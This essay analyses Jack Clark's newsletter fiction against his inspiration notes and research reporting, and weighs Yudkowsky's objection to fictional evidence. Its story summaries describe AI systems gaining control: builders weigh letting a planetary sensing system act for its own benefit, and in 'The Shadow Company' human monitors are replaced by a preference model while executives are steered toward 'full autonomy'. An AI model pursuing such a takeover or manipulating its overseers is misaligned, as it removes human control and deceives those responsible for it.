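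He takes up those questions in the story "The World is the Map", which is set in 2062 and narrated by one of the builders of a system called the Grand Project. Governments and companies fund the system, and it runs in data centres around the world. The builders have connected it to solar panels, wind gauges, counts of pedestrians in every major city, and the results of facial recognition on billions of people. The system learns general rules from this data and begins to imagine worlds that do not exist, which the builders can view through a program. Some of what it imagines is harmless, such as streetlights that burn green. In one version, though, electricity goes only to industrial areas, and nature slowly takes over the places where people used to live, which reduces the risk from extreme weather.

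The builders decide that most of these worlds fit their idea of good, and wonder whether to let the system act. It could switch solar panels on and off to balance a continent's grid, reorganise shipping, or experiment with the sensors in everybody's phone. The narrator ends by asking whether to let it "optimize things not just for our benefit, but for its own". According to the bracketed heading, a "Grand Project-class" intercept program picked up this text, so the system may already be reading its builders' discussion.

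Clark lists four inspirations. The shared map comes from spatial AI, and the dreaming comes from "World Models", a paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that he had covered in issue 88. They trained a system to predict what happens in two games, a car race and a version of the shooter Doom, and in Doom they let an AI player practise inside the predictions. They could make this imagined Doom more random, with more enemies and less predictable fireballs, and players trained in the harder version did well in the real game. The third inspiration, reinforcement learning, is a way to get from prediction to action. The fourth is Jorge Luis Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius", in which a secret society writes an encyclopedia of an invented planet and the real world starts to imitate that planet.

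In his summary of Davison's paper, Clark does not suggest that the map would control anything. He added that step in the story, where the builders consider it because the system's visions look good on the whole, though they do not seem to dwell on the empty suburbs.

Clark may also have drawn on a source he didn't list, an essay by the leading machine learning researcher Michael Jordan that he covered in the same issue. Jordan thought that his field paid too much attention to imitating human intelligence and too little to connecting and managing millions of machines. He wanted something like air traffic control for self-driving cars, and a new branch of engineering to build "planetary-scale inference-and-decision-making systems". The Grand Project fits that description well, though its builders have finished only the inference part and are nervous about the decision-making. Clark noticed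 that Jordan had thanked Jeff Bezos for reading a draft, and remarked that Amazon was as well placed as any company to build such a system.

### The bad back in issue 80

Issue 80 also had an obvious subject for a story that Clark did not use. Facebook researchers had published DensePose, a system that turns ordinary photos or video of people into three-dimensional models of their bodies. They had trained it with 5 million marked points on people in 50,000 images. On a single graphics card, it could process more than 20 small frames a second, even with dozens of people in the picture.

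Clark thought this would be very useful for watching crowds. An operator could use it to flag movements that seemed to come before a protest or a riot. The researchers had not mentioned surveillance, and he asked whether Facebook had even discussed it or had any guidelines for releasing such systems. He included OpenAI among the organisations that needed to be better at this. In the issue's title, he wrote that Facebook "accidentally releases a surveillance-AI tool".

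The next story is about an injured veteran and his exoskeleton, and the only surveillance in it is the hospital's CCTV. Clark's inspiration note, which ends with "intermittent back trouble, physiotherapy, walking sticks", explains this better than the newsletter's reporting does.

A year later he wrote a story that would have suited DensePose much better. In "The sense of being looked at", from issue 138, a single machine can use nearly every camera in the world. Each day it studies a different kind of thing, and millions of people try to work out why. Yesterday it studied hummingbirds. This morning the narrator wakes to find the bedroom camera pointing at the bed, and all the cameras in the street turn to follow the narrator to breakfast. Two issues later Clark reported on CityFlow, a dataset for tracking cars with 40 cameras at ten junctions, and complained again that the researchers had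 not discussed surveillance. The story came first, so the report cannot have inspired it, but he had been worrying about surveillance for some time.

He was not always worried, though. In issue 136, Clark welcomed DeepMind's work on predicting the output of wind farms as a step towards a "sense&respond infrastructure for the entire planet". He used almost the same phrase in issue 139 for software that predicts where poachers will strike. Rangers in a Cambodian park removed 521 snares in a month with its help, compared with a monthly average of 101. But a year earlier, he had written rather sinister fiction about such a system, the Grand Project, which senses the whole planet and may soon respond to it.

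### Fifteen inspiration notes

One match and one mismatch do not show what was usual, so a small count was made for this report. It covers the notes in fifteen issues read in full: 88 to 92 from 2018, 136 to 140 from 2019, and 215 to 219 from 2020. Every story in these issues has a note, and the notes contain 63 entries in total.

| Kind of entry | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and technology | 34 | "World Models", overfitting, food delivery robots |
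| General ideas | 16 | jurisdiction, memory as therapy, economic incentives |
| Fiction, film and games | 6 | Borges, Raymond Chandler, Hammer Horror |
| History and current events | 4 | geopolitics, the Pugwash conferences of scientists |
| Personal experience | 3 | a conversation in a student bar |

Another reader might sort some of these differently. Two of the three entries under personal experience are doubtful, since Clark wrote only "pets" in one note and "the sense of being stared at by something conscious" in another. The third, a conversation, is certain. Clark had been talking to a biologist in a bar at MIT about how few genes a cell needs to stay alive, and how hard it is to find out what each one does. That week he wrote "The Probe", in which two men switch off parts of a machine to see what they are for.

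Only one of the fifteen notes, in issue 91, names a piece of research from the same issue. At least four others share a broad topic with the news in their issue. Issue 139, for example, has a report on drones that protect firefighters, and Clark lists "increasingly capable drones" under the story, "Beaming In". In the story, a group of very powerful people settle matters that will affect millions while on a mountain walk. They attend remotely, so a distant observer would see only a cloud of drones, which carry the equipment that lets the walkers see, smell and touch the place.

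Research often took a while to reach the fiction, so a search within single issues misses some links. Clark reported on Ha and Schmidhuber's "World Models" in issue 88, then named it under the stories in issues 89 and 91. In the issue 89 story, a detective moves sliders to explore a delivery robot's picture of the city. The detective is adjusting hidden variables, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did for a different purpose, to make their simulated version of the game Doom harder.

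Such links are harder to trace in the later notes. Across these fifteen notes, Clark names research papers only in the 2018 group. In 2019 and 2020 he preferred general terms such as "meta-learning" or "language models". The sample also covers only about a tenth of the issues from those years, and because it consists of three runs of consecutive issues, a single interest of Clark's can appear more than once.

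### Links the notes leave out

"The Shadow Company", in issue 216, probably draws on a news item that its note does not mention. In that item, Clark described how Google researchers had used machine learning to produce a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, and had then used it to train new optimisers. He called such projects "flywheels", in which people do less and less of the direct work and more of the managing.

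In the story, a company builds a secret data centre that learns to imitate the company itself. Executives start to take its advice, then hand over whole business processes to it. Human operators monitor it at first, but the company eventually trains a model of their preferences and replaces them with it. Some executives start getting a weekly email headed "Timeline to Full Autonomy". They cannot remember agreeing to this, but feel sure it is what they want. Clark's note mentions learning from human preferences and economic incentives. The story seems to take his thought about flywheels a few steps further, though the only evidence for that is the resemblance.

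Sometimes the fiction was well ahead of the news. In "Red Square AI", in issue 136, the narrator, an internet detective, suspects that a country has built something new. Previously obscure authors are proving theorems at a surprising rate, and the country's hackers are getting into systems that everybody had thought secure. The news in that issue doesn't mention machines that prove theorems. About a year and a half later, in issue 214, Clark reported that OpenAI's GPT-f had proved 56 per cent of the theorems in a test, compared with 21 per cent for the previous best system.

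### The week of GPT-2

In February 2019 Clark's employer, OpenAI, announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI initially released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. Some researchers accused it of hype, and others of breaking with the field's habit of publishing openly.

Clark wrote only briefly about the release in issue 134. The item is in the slot for OpenAI's announcements, begins "We've trained", and has no "Why it matters" comment. Clark says that the release led to a "robust discussion" of publication norms and of how to deal with the media, but he never says that OpenAI had held back the full model, so readers who had missed the controversy would not have learned what it was about. He writes instead that three or four days in the middle of a Twitter controversy gave him more sympathy with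 articles about how heavy use of the site affects people's mental health.

Clark discussed openness and harm in AI research more directly elsewhere in the newsletter. When Google made a collection of synthetic speech to help researchers detect fake audio, he thought it valuable for developers to discuss the wider effects of their own technology. OpenAI had just done so with GPT-2, and he had criticised Facebook for not doing so with DensePose. In issue 137 he covered an argument by John Langford of Microsoft that conferences should encourage researchers to submit their code but not force them to. Clark called the balance between openness and harm one of the main challenges in AI research, but didn't mention GPT-2 or his own connection with it. He was more careful in issue 215, telling readers that he belonged to a working group on publication norms and so had "some bias".

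He also reported results that were awkward for OpenAI. In the same issue, he covered a small model from a team in Munich that had beaten GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, on a set of language tests, scoring 74.0 to GPT-3's 71.8. The model had about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, which he called "honkingly large".

The story in the GPT-2 issue, "AGI Romance", has almost nothing to do with the controversy. A man and a woman fall in love while building the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. She notices that when she smiles at him, the machine smiles at her, and she takes this as a sign that it knows they like each other. He thinks it is predicting what the two of them will do. GPT-2 also works by predicting, but it predicts the next piece of text, and Clark does not mention language models in his note. The first thing he lists is "Calm",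 which he may have wanted after the week he had just had. He said that GPT-2 helped to write the bedtime story in issue 176, but he does not say that about this one.

### Clark on imagination and fiction

Clark does not explain in these issues why he writes fiction. He comes closest in his report on "World Models", which he opens with an anecdote about a basketball experiment. As he tells it, people who only imagined practising for two weeks played better afterwards than people who had done nothing, but worse than people who had practised. Clark wrote that brains are "simulation engines" and that time spent simulating a problem improves the chance of solving it. He was writing about software, but the same argument would also defend Tech Tales.

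Clark also seems to enjoy how much a very short piece can convey. The story in issue 135 is just a list of titles from an imaginary book of essays, including one on the "very private life" of an AI newsreader and another on the unpredictable rise of human slam poetry. In the note, he suggests that titles contain more information than people think.

He took a more commercial view of fiction in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He expected AI systems to extend large fictional worlds such as Warhammer 40,000, but he thought people would still want some things to come from a person, even one who had used AI to make them. He had seen the commercial side of writing as a reporter, when he covered databases and colleagues' stories about Justin Bieber brought in the readers who kept him employed.

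### The objection from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a general objection to using stories this way in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He was annoyed by people who brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in serious discussions of AI. Writers choose events because they make a good story, so an event in a film is no evidence that it will happen in life. A forecaster can also give odds on several outcomes or admit to having no idea, but a novelist has to choose one. People then tend to reason from that outcome, even when they know it is made up.

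Detail makes this worse because it can make a scenario feel more likely. Each added detail actually lowers the probability, since all the details have to come true. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters who were asked about a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those who were asked about a break alone.

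For "The World is the Map" to come true, at least five things would have to happen. Somebody would have to connect most of the world's sensors to one system, governments and companies would have to fund it together, and the system would have to learn to imagine other worlds. Its builders would then have to find a way to see what it imagines and be tempted to give it control. If, for illustration, each of these has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, though it feels more likely than that when one reads it.

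The newsletter's layout may add to the problem. The story comes straight after real news, and Clark lists real papers beneath it, which can make the story seem better supported than it is. Ha and Schmidhuber's system learned to play two games, which is very little evidence about a machine that runs the world's power grids.

Issue 91 also has an example of what bothered Yudkowsky. Clark had testified that week at a congressional hearing on AI policy, where one member played a clip of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, refusing to open the pod bay doors. The member was making a point about whether people can understand AI systems. Clark filed this under "Things that make you go hmmmmm", one issue after he published "The Probe", a story in which two men die behind a locked door.

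The best reply is that a story can be useful without being evidence. In issue 216, Clark reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, was selling a board game called Hedgemony. Its designers first made it to help the Pentagon write its 2018 defence strategy. Players act as the United States, China, Russia and other countries over five imaginary years. They learn which choices they might face, and which they had not thought about, without having to believe that the game's winner would win in reality. "The World is the Map" can work in the same way. Somebody who builds a shared map of the world should decide in advance who may let it act, even if the chance of Clark's exact scenario is far below 3 per cent.

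It also helps that Clark wrote so many stories, because they contradict one another. In five issues in the autumn of 2020, rival powers race to build a computer that will end their war, a company drifts into handing control to a machine, and inspectors enforce a legal limit on sentience. A regular reader is less likely to fixate on one future than someone who has only seen *The Terminator*. But nearly all the stories assume that AI will become very powerful, so their variety doesn't help readers if that assumption is wrong.

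That assumption has held up well so far, and Clark's own mistakes were in the other direction. Conversations with Tyler introduced him as someone who had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He predicted economic growth of 3 to 5 per cent a year, while more excited forecasters talked about 20 to 30 per cent. Years of writing stories about planetary machines had evidently not made his forecasts extravagant.
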